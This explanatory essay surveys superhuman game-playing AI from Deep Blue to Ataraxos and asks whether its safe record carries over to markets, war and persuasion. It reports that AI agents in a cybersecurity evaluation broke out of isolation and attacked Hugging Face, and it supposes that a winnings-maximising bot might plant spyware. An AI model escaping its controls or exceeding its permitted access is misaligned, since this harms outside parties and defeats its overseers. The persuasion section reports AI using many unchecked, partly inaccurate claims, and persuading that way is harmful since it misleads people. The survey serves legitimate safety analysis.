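# The safety of superhuman AI in markets, negotiation and war

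## What superhuman game-playing systems achieved

Since 1997, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have beaten the best human players at chess, Go, poker and a growing number of other games. Companies and armed forces now use or test AI to set prices, trade securities, bargain and plan military operations. The safety question is whether systems that outperform people in these settings can be used with as little harm as the game systems caused. Those who built the game systems had such uses in mind early on. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientists Brown and Sandholm (2017), presents a poker program and lists business strategy, negotiation, strategic pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military applications as settings that share a central feature of poker: each side has information the other lacks.

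### The terms, and a game with two pennies

A system is *superhuman* at a task when, under stated conditions, it does better on average than the best humans. It may still lose a quarter of its games to a strong opponent, and the term applies only to the rules and time limits under which the system was tested.

A contest is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two-player poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins comes from the other. In a *general-sum* game, the parties can gain together or lose together. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price may both end up better off, and two firms in a price war may both lose money.

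A *strategy* is a plan that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player could face. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

The game of matching pennies shows why this idea matters so much in two-player zero-sum games. Ann and Ben each put down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice. If the coins match, Ben pays Ann $1. If they differ, Ann pays Ben $1. Suppose Ann shows heads with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so Ann's average winnings per round are (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) dollars. If Ann sets *p* at one half, her average winnings are zero whatever Ben does, even if he knows her strategy in advance. The same holds for Ben when *q* is one half, so the equilibrium is for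 both players to flip fair coins. The average result under it, zero, is the *value* of the game.

Now suppose Ann has noticed that Ben favours heads, and shows heads 60% of the time to profit from it.

| How often Ben shows heads | Ann's average result at 50% heads | Ann's average result at 60% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −20 cents |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | 0 | +8 cents |
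| Always | 0 | +20 cents |

If Ben shows heads 70% of the time, Ann earns 8 cents a round, but he can take 20 cents a round from her by switching to tails. Those 20 cents are the *exploitability* of her strategy, which is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. More exactly, Brown and Sandholm subtract what an exact solution of the game would lose, which is zero in matching pennies.

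The value of a game need not be zero. If Ben pays $3 when both coins show heads and $1 when both show tails, while Ann pays $2 for any mismatch, Ann's best strategy is to show heads three times in eight. She then loses 12.5 cents a round on average, whether Ben shows heads or tails. Her equilibrium strategy still guarantees her the value of the game, which here is slightly negative. Players can cancel a built-in disadvantage by swapping sides, as chess players do with white and black.

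In matching pennies, a player who uses the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, point out that in more complicated games an opponent who makes mistakes will lose to an equilibrium strategy, even if the player using it doesn't look for those mistakes. They also say that every superhuman system for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker was built by trying to approximate an equilibrium.

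Most of the systems below found their strategies through *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play can work without human examples, but on its own it may never settle on a strategy. In matching pennies, if Ann leans towards heads, Ben learns to show tails. Ann then learns to show tails too, so Ben switches to heads, and the cycle continues. Much of the mathematics in this field is about damping or averaging out such cycles so that training ends near the equilibrium.

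### Why the guarantee stops at two players

The guarantee disappears when there is a third player, even if the game stays zero-sum. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each show a coin. If all three match, no money changes hands; otherwise the odd one out pays $1 to each of the other two. When all three flip fair coins, each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if Ben and Cara both show heads every time, Ann's fair coin makes her the odd one out in half the rounds, and she pays $2 each time. She loses $1 a round on average even though she has kept to her equilibrium strategy. This can happen without any agreement between Ben and Cara, if they simply share the habit of showing heads. If they do agree to secretly flip one coin to decide what both will show, Ann loses $1 a round on average whatever strategy she uses.

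The three-player game also has more than one equilibrium. Everyone showing heads is one, because anyone who switches alone pays $2, and everyone showing tails is another. If Ann shows tails while Ben and Cara show heads, all three are playing equilibrium strategies, but Ann loses every round. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Spacing the players evenly is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, and players who each work one out alone are unlikely to arrive at the same one. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

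The same problem arises with two players if their interests overlap. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gains 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and loses 10 if they choose differently and collide. Both conventions are equilibria, but a driver who keeps left has no protection against one who keeps right. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum, either, and in theory even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find outside special cases.

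### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

The first landmark came in chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. IBM's history of the project, *Deep Blue*, attributes the machine's strength to brute force, with 32 processors working in parallel to evaluate 200 million positions a second. Winning by one point over six games, the first of which Kasparov won, was weak evidence that the machine was the better player. The next two decades removed that doubt, as chess programs with very similar designs moved steadily further beyond human level (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

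A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo handled this by combining *reinforcement learning* with Monte Carlo tree search. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations of the game and concentrates on those that look promising. AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, running on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

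AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search uses these to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. After each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Silver and colleagues repeated this for 700,000 steps from a random start. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In 100 games of shogi (Japanese chess) against the champion program Elmo, it won 90 and lost 8. At Go, it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

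None of those opponents was human, so the case for calling AlphaZero superhuman rests on its results against programs that were already stronger than people. That inference is hard to dispute for chess. But the result is limited in scope, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the network that had mastered shogi could not play Go well.

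### Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. In poker, players hold private cards, and if a player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold. Players therefore have to mix bluffs and honest bets in the right proportions, much as they mix heads and tails in matching pennies.

Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm described in 2017, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many to work through, so Libratus computed a strategy in advance for a smaller, simplified version. During play, it then computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the program's estimates of what the opponent can earn are off by at most Δ, the strategy from this second step is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one the step could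 have found. Each night, a third component calculated replies to bet sizes that the human players had used often and that the precomputed strategy did not yet cover.

In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. It beat each of the four, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or more than 17,000 over the match. The big blind is the compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes. Nobody knows how far the full strategy was from equilibrium, because Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly only in scaled-down versions of poker.

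Two years later, Brown and Sandholm took on six-player poker with Pluribus, where the theory offered much less. For the reasons the three-coin game shows, they aimed to build a program that consistently beat elite players in practice, rather than one that reached equilibrium.

Pluribus works in two stages. In the first, it computes a strategy for the whole game before facing any opponent. Its designers call this strategy the *blueprint*. To keep the task manageable, the program considers between one and 14 bet sizes at any decision and treats similar hands as identical. It then plays against copies of itself, choosing actions at random to begin with. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse every alternative would have done. It can do this because it has access to all six copies' strategies. If calling a bet led to an average loss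 of $200 where folding would have lost $50, the program adds $150 to a running total for folding in that situation, called *counterfactual regret*, and folds more often there in later hands. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the strategies used in training is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. That proof does not hold for six players. The program is guaranteed only to do as well, on average over training, as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight against the same opponents, which are copies of itself.

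Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, at a cost that Brown and Sandholm put at about $144.

The second stage is search during play. Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds, then searches for a strategy better suited to the current hand. Chess programs search by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach, but this method fails when information is hidden. If Ann assumes in a coin-matching game that Ben will keep flipping a fair coin, showing heads every time seems as good as any other plan, but Ben can exploit it once he notices. To avoid this mistake, Pluribus assumes that each player can choose among four strategies beyond the point where the search stops: the blueprint itself, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan scores badly because one of the four will exploit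 it. Pluribus also works out a strategy balanced across every hand it could be holding before it acts on the hand it has. Each search takes between one and 33 seconds on two processors.

Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns in groups of five against a single copy of Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands, the program won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction for some of the luck. Brown and Sandholm regard that as a very high rate for this form of poker. The standard error was 25 thousandths, more than half the estimate, so the experiment showed that the program was profitable (*p* = 0.028) but did not measure its win rate precisely. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard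 error of 15 thousandths. The copies did not know whom they faced and could not collude.

The claim that Pluribus is superhuman therefore rests on its results, without a theorem to support it. Its win is good evidence of its strength in six-player poker against people who play for themselves. The experiment hid the professionals' names from one another and paid them according to individual performance, so they had little chance to team up as Ben and Cara did. There are few examples of strong AI play in games with more than two sides. Another well-known one is Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

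### Video games and Stratego

Earlier systems had played turn-based games, but two systems of 2019 played fast video games in which each side sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recognised that one match could not rule out hidden weaknesses, so they opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. However, the humans abandoned almost half of the games it won, and it played a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 characters.

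AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in what its developers called a league. In simple self-play, a program plays against its current self. The league also included agents trained to find and exploit weaknesses in the others. Brown and Sandholm report that AlphaStar and another video-game system beat top humans, but they add in a footnote that people learned to beat both systems as they gained experience against them. They suggest that the training methods may be responsible, since neither was guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies existed for both games, but the programs had not necessarily found them. Researchers later beat superhuman Go programs too.

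Humans stayed ahead of AI in Stratego for longer than in any of these games. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of the pieces, whereas a poker player has to allow for 1,326 possible hands an opponent might hold. DeepMind (2022) reported that its DeepNash system reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, but the best humans remained ahead.

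The strongest system to date is Ataraxos, presented in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). It cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network proposes moves, a second predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search tests moves against a sample of those predictions. Its designers address the cycling problem of self-play by starting two settings high and lowering them together. One controls how strongly training holds the strategy back from extremes, and the other limits how far each update can move it.

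Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion who has spent more weeks at number one than any other player, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and received a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Twenty games is a small sample, but a series in which only the human can learn comes closer to measuring exploitability than an ordinary match does. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

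### Where game-playing AI stands in 2026

By 2026, hidden information was no longer the barrier it had been in the years of Libratus. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods of Ataraxos to a shorter form of Stratego and to two card games, Hanabi, which is fully cooperative, and *dou dizhu*, in which a team of two plays against a single player. In both card games they achieved the best results of any program so far, which is a weaker claim than beating the best people.

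The methods have also become simpler and need less computation. MIT's news article *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* covers research showing that, in a set of standard test games, algorithms derived from game theory do not clearly outperform general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which shift probability towards actions that turned out well. Researchers had long assumed that they would. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies the general-purpose approach to a real-time strategy game with a public ladder of human players. The researchers used no league, no human examples and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent finished first in ten consecutive weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to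 67 and 32 to 18. The first of these opponents, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, won about one game in four.

All of this work depends on being able to play the game millions of times with very little time and money. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Generals.io easily meets that condition. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million game turns a second on a single graphics processor. When they replayed 10,000 ranked games in it, every square of the board matched the live game on every turn.

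## Whether the safe record of game systems carries over

Chess, Go and poker programs have outplayed people for almost thirty years without injuring anyone or crashing a market. It is tempting to conclude that superhuman systems for pricing, bargaining or war would be just as safe. The inference has some appeal, because the methods do seem to transfer. Tuomas Sandholm told Fortune (2017), just after Libratus won, that he saw poker as a benchmark and not as an application. In his view the algorithms work for any contest with hidden information, including those in business and war. That is a claim about performance. A method can perform just as well in a new setting and do much more damage there, so the argument for safety needs further premises about the setting itself. There are seven:

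1. The system can make only legal moves.
2. The score is all that anyone wants from the contest.
3. Losing costs little, so the system can lose as often as it needs to in training.
4. The opponents have agreed to play.
5. The contest affects nobody outside it.
6. Few systems act at once.
7. People have time to review what the system does.

Each premise rules out one way of doing harm. Where a premise fails, the game record provides no evidence about that harm, because it could never have occurred in a game. For example, Go has no bystanders, so a program designed to protect them would have the same safety record as one designed without considering them.

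| Premise | Go | Online poker for money | A price-setting firm | An air battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only legal moves | Yes; the software rejects any other | At the table, but not on the players' computers | No; the software can do things that the law forbids | No; a weapon can hit a protected target |
| Only the score matters | Yes | For most players, though some play for company or fun | No; the firm also wants to keep its customers | No; governments also want to limit the war |
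| Losing is cheap and repeatable | Yes | Only in simulation | Partly; the firm can try out small price changes | Only in simulation |
| Opponents agreed to play | Yes | Not against a hidden bot | Rivals chose the market, but not the algorithm | No |
| No effect on outsiders | Yes | Doubtful, if bots drive people out of the game | No; customers pay the prices that result | No; civilians may die |
| Few systems at once | Yes | Not where bots fill the tables | Not if rivals automate too | Depends on the forces |
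| Time for review | Yes | Seconds per decision | Depends on how often prices change | Often very little |

The second premise is easy to overlook. A Go player who wins by half a point has fully achieved the goal of the game. In war, a squadron could shoot down every opposing aircraft and still leave its government in a wider war it had wanted to avoid. A system trained on the number of aircraft shot down would receive a perfect score for that outcome.

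The price-setting firm falls somewhere between Go and the air battle. The seventh premise holds if a manager approves new prices every Monday, but not if the software changes them every few minutes. The argument therefore can't be accepted or rejected for pricing as a whole.

### Poker bots on sites with real stakes

Online poker comes closest to testing this argument, because the rules stay the same while money and anonymous strangers are added. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012) describes bots that could already win tens of thousands of dollars on major sites. PokerStars removed the accounts it identified and confiscated their winnings. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) reports that far stronger bots began to appear around 2014.

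The best-known poker bot operation was Bot Farm Corporation, a group of mathematically gifted students in Siberia. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) investigates the group. UKNIP's *Will AI Help or Hurt Poker Players* reports that the group's software imitated mouse movements, produced convincing chat messages and varied its decision times to pass for a person.

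Kit Chellel, who led the investigation, said in an interview (Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry, 2024, *Poker bots have invaded online gambling*) that modern bots play better than the best professionals who have ever lived. This is a reporter's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a controlled match like the one Libratus played. His account of the business is more important here. People lose to bots without knowing they are playing one, and some sites have invited bots in to keep the tables busy and customers playing for longer. Sites also earn money from every account, so they have little commercial reason to exclude all the bots.

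Poker bots may harm more than the players they beat. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes Chellel's warning that hobbyists are getting tired of losing and are quitting the game. Without their money, professionals would have nothing to win and the sites would have no share to take.

Nobody outside the sites knows how common bots are. UKNIP reports that in 2023 the operator 888poker banned 161 accounts for using bots or computer advice during play, and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 players, or about $89 each. Shortgo's *Poker bots dominate* describes a much higher estimate by MTT Database Review, a group of independent analysts. After studying 3.78 million tournament hand histories from one new site, the group concluded that bots had played more than 70% of the hands. It listed almost 11,500 suspect accounts, while the operator had banned 724. The group's detection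 methods found almost no matches in data from a large established site, which makes a simple statistical error less likely, but only the operator's own records could show whether the estimate is right.

The bots made only legal bets. The harm arose because opponents had not agreed to play against software, there were many bots, and the sites had reasons to tolerate them. The harm was fairly modest, and the sites repaired some of it. Poker bots are a clear counterexample to the claim that a harmless game program stays harmless when the stakes are real, but they are weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

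Real money also tempts people to win at poker by means outside the game. Infobae's *Asistente de IA descubrió un programa espía que dejaba ver las cartas* (2026) reports that an attacker hid spyware in two programs that people use to play at several tables at once, and could then see opponents' screens, including their cards. People familiar with the case put the takings at between $1.5 million and $4 million. Nobody has suggested that an AI system was behind the fraud, and an AI assistant helped one victim discover it. But while Libratus could only fold, call or bet, a system trained to maximise winnings and given free use of a computer would also have the option of planting spyware.

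### Sandholm's companies

Sandholm took the methods into business and defence. In early 2018 he founded Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use. Simonite (2019), in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon*, reported from public records that the company had received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that speeds up the military's adoption of commercial technology. A longer extract from the same report, in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, mentions at least one other government contract. Sandholm said the system could handle simulations of where to place military units, but he and the agency declined to discuss particular projects.

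Sandholm's companies also serve private customers. Quartz reports that Optimized Markets uses the laboratory's research to improve strategies for selling advertising campaigns. Business Chief's *Pentagon spends $10mn on poker playing AI Libratus* names another firm, Strategic Machine, that would bring Libratus's decision-making to private companies. Quartz also reports that the last slide of a talk Sandholm gave to Microsoft engineers listed war gaming, the planning and purchase of forces, and military planning at every level down to the tactical.

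These reports describe military use only in war games and simulations that people use to explore plans. None of them describes any harm, or a poker algorithm controlling a weapon. Several of the premises hold in war games and simulations, since a simulated defeat does no real damage and planners have time to think before they act on a recommendation.

Commanders may still find Strategy Robot's advice hard to judge. The professionals who played Libratus were unnerved by its switches between timid and very aggressive play, and Simonite's report suggests that Strategy Robot's advice might be just as surprising. In poker, another hundred thousand hands will show whether a strange move was brilliant or a mistake, but a general can't test a strange plan by repeating a real campaign. Simulating more battles will help only to the extent that the simulation represents the enemy accurately.

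### Rules, limits and tests outside games

Those who think the safe record carries over can point out that markets and armies also have rules, limits and tests. Exchanges reject orders that break their requirements. A firm can forbid its software to change a price by more than 5% a day. Armed forces have rules of engagement and a chain of command, and they rehearse operations. On this view, trading differs from Go only in degree, and careful engineering can narrow the difference.

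The comparison with games is partly right. A price limit in the software works like a rule of Go, because a forbidden price never takes effect. Competition law and the law of armed conflict, however, forbid acts that remain possible, and a court or regulator responds afterwards if it finds out. Anyone defending the comparison can therefore rely fully only on limits that somebody has thought of and that software can measure and enforce. For example, a daily limit on price changes would not stop two firms' algorithms from raising prices together by 1% a week.

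In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) respond to a version of this defence, which holds that existing laws and institutions are enough. They argue that a capable system can model the rules that govern it and search for gaps faster than regulators can close them. They also note that making cars safe took design changes, such as seat belts and crumple zones, as well as penalties. The history of cars supports their point about design, but it also gives some support to the defence, since cars did become much safer once designers and regulators worked on the problem.

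Finding out that a system isn't good enough can also do more harm in war than in a game. Before the 2017 match, Sandholm gave Libratus about an even chance of winning. Digital Trends remarks that such odds are fine when only reputations are at stake, but nowhere near good enough on a battlefield. A commander can lower the risk by running many simulated battles, but the move from simulation to real battle happens only once.

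### Permeable and impermeable sandboxes

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how much the outside world and the setting in which a system acts affect each other. The researchers use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox is *permeable* to the extent that events inside it affect the outside world and events outside affect it, and *impermeable* if it is sealed off. The researchers also distinguish sandboxes that people build on purpose from those that emerge as more people adopt AI agents. They expect that, unless something changes, the agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly permeable.

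A game of Go between two programs is nearly impermeable, since little except prize money and prestige passes between it and the outside world. Online poker is permeable because players exchange chips for money. An army's war game is permeable too, even if it looks sealed while it runs, because its results matter only through their influence on what officers later do.

Tomašev and colleagues observe that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless. This is a serious problem for the argument that the safe record of game systems carries over. Those systems were safe largely because nothing important crossed the sandbox boundary, whereas a pricing system is useful because it changes what real customers pay. The same price changes cause both its benefits and its harms, so sealing the system off would remove both.

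Partial barriers are still possible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving AI agents their own currency, with regulation and some human oversight at the points where it converts into ordinary money, so that a crisis among the agents would be less likely to spread. They want such barriers in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and people often won't be able to supervise them in real time. They also point out that no single company controls how permeable the whole economy is. A bank that isolates its own agents remains exposed if its trading partners don't isolate theirs. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments testing how well a separate currency would contain a crisis.

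AI systems can act outside a test environment even when its builders try to isolate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls OpenAI had put in place to isolate them from the internet.

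### When the other players respond

Trivedi and colleagues argue more broadly against inferring good results in the world from good test results. They call an approach to building AI *solipsistic* if it treats the world as something that does not react. Such an approach assumes that the system's behaviour does not change its surroundings, that conditions in use will match those in training, and that other people and programs are patterns to predict rather than players with their own plans. They argue that a superintelligence built this way would be extremely good at fixed tasks but unlikely to be cooperative.

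The main argument is that other players adapt to a system once it is in use, so results based on past data overstate how well it will do. In Ann and Ben's coin game, for example, Ben has been showing heads 70% of the time, and Ann works out from past rounds that she can profit by showing heads more often. But suppose Ben notices and shows heads four percentage points less often for every point Ann goes above 50%.

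| How often Ann shows heads | How often Ben then shows heads | Ann's forecast from past rounds | Ann's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 52.5% | 60% | +2 cents | +1 cent |
| 55% | 50% | +4 cents | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | +8 cents | −8 cents |

Above 52.5%, every change that improves Ann's forecast makes her actual result worse. Trivedi and colleagues call this the *self-undermining property*. If *J*<sub>train</sub> is a system's performance on past data and *J*<sub>deploy</sub> is its performance in use, the property holds when ∇*J*<sub>train</sub> · ∇*J*<sub>deploy</sub> < 0, meaning that the change that most improves performance on past data reduces performance in use.

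The proof separates what the system would gain from a change if no one else responded from what it loses because they do. When Ann is at 53%, each further percentage point of heads would gain her about a third of a cent if Ben did nothing, but his response costs her about half a cent. The property follows whenever the response is harmful and strong enough. If Ben moved by less than a fifth of a point for each point Ann moved, she could profitably go all the way to 100% heads.

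Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a sufficiently capable system could simply predict how others will respond to it. Nobody has data on how people will behave around a system that has never existed. People may also change their behaviour because they know a system is predicting it. A system can model its opponent's model of it, and so on, but it has to stop at some level, and there it again treats the opponent as fixed. They add that even a perfect forecast would not make it legitimate to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it.

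The argument barely applies to two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy such as Ann's fair coin is safe however the opponent adapts. But this only protects against changes of strategy within the game, and people can also leave. Trivedi and colleagues count leaving as a form of adaptation, and Chellel describes it happening in online poker, where a bot could play flawlessly and still run out of opponents.

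The proof also doesn't cover some pricing cases, because it assumes that other players' responses hurt the system's owner. If one firm's algorithm raises its price and a rival's algorithm follows, both firms may earn more while their customers lose. Trivedi and colleagues cover such cases with a separate idea, *equilibrium selection risk*, the danger that a new system moves a market or a society from a better equilibrium to a worse one. This risk may matter more for safety than the one the proof addresses, because a company has much less reason to correct a system that profits at its customers' expense than one that loses it money.

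The paper also proves less than its title suggests. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. No single system could do that, however its developers trained it, so the claim that a solipsistic system is unlikely to be cooperative is weaker than it sounds. It does not imply that such a system would be hostile or would break its promises. Developers also do not have to build solipsistic systems. Training against opponents who adapt is standard practice in game AI, and Trivedi and colleagues accept that researchers have studied such methods for years. They object that this work remains peripheral to how companies build their most advanced models.

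The most important claim for superhuman systems is that the problem grows with capability, because a stronger system gives others more reason to adapt. In support, Trivedi and colleagues cite language models that retaliate and don't forgive in repeated games, and learning agents that keep finding unexpected exploits as they scale. These cases show that capable systems can behave badly towards other players. But to show that more capable systems behave worse, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger systems in the same contest, against opponents who are free to respond.

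## How far AI outperforms humans in real contests

Trivedi and colleagues' warning applies most to very capable systems, so it matters how capable AI already is outside games. A claim that AI beats people in some field may mean that it is faster, is better at one skill, wins in a simulation, or wins the real contest. A trading program may place orders a thousand times faster than a person and still lose money. Software that outshoots a fighter pilot in a simulator may be unable to find the enemy in real combat.

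### Air combat and drone racing

The best-known air combat test is a set of simulated dogfights held in August 2020. DARPA (2020), the Pentagon's research agency, reports that an AI system built by Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot in five straight fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes the pilot, call sign "Banger", as a recent graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors.

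The conditions of DARPA's simulated dogfight favoured the AI. DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) compares the format to Second World War combat, with two aircraft fighting each other using only forward guns. Aviation Today (2020) adds that Heron's system had perfect information about the state of both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The trial also left out finding the other aircraft first, which is much of real air combat.

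According to Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, the system fired while the two aircraft were flying towards each other, a shot that air forces ban in training because the planes might collide. (He gives the score as 15–0, but DARPA ran the trial and is the better source for the score.) The system wasn't programmed to use this tactic. It learned it in a simulator, where a collision harms no one, while human pilots train under the ban. The trial shows superhuman aim in a simulation, but part of the winning margin may reflect what each side was allowed to practise.

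Scharre argues that such advantages will still matter in war, where nobody has to slow a machine down to make the fight fair. He also warns that game-playing systems adapt poorly to change. OpenAI's engineers had to rework their Dota 2 system whenever the game's publisher added characters or altered the map, and an enemy in war can make much larger changes.

According to DefenceTalk's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, DARPA's next step was to test algorithms on real aircraft. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The flights show that software can manoeuvre a real fighter close to another one, but not whether it does so better than a pilot, because the Air Force did not publish who won.

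In June 2022 Swift, an autonomous racing drone developed at the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races were physical, and Swift relied on its own camera and sensors. But it had trained for that particular course and did not have to evade attack.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

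| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
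| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after coaching, though the debaters' own improvement may have been chance. Both figures compare debaters with the AI conversations from the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average.

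Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

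Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Training a system only to persuade would therefore do little to make it truthful.

The result depends on speed, but it still matters because nobody in a text chat can force the other side to type slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken conversation, where the advantage might shrink because both sides can talk only as fast as a person can listen.

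In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than agreeing to a monthly payment, but it is still an action rather than a survey answer.

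The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

AI is superhuman at persuading strangers in short text conversations, by the definition used for the game systems. But no rival persuader argued the other side in any of those conversations, so they did not test this skill in a contest. In an election or a lobbying campaign, both sides reach the same people, and both may use AI.

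### Negotiation

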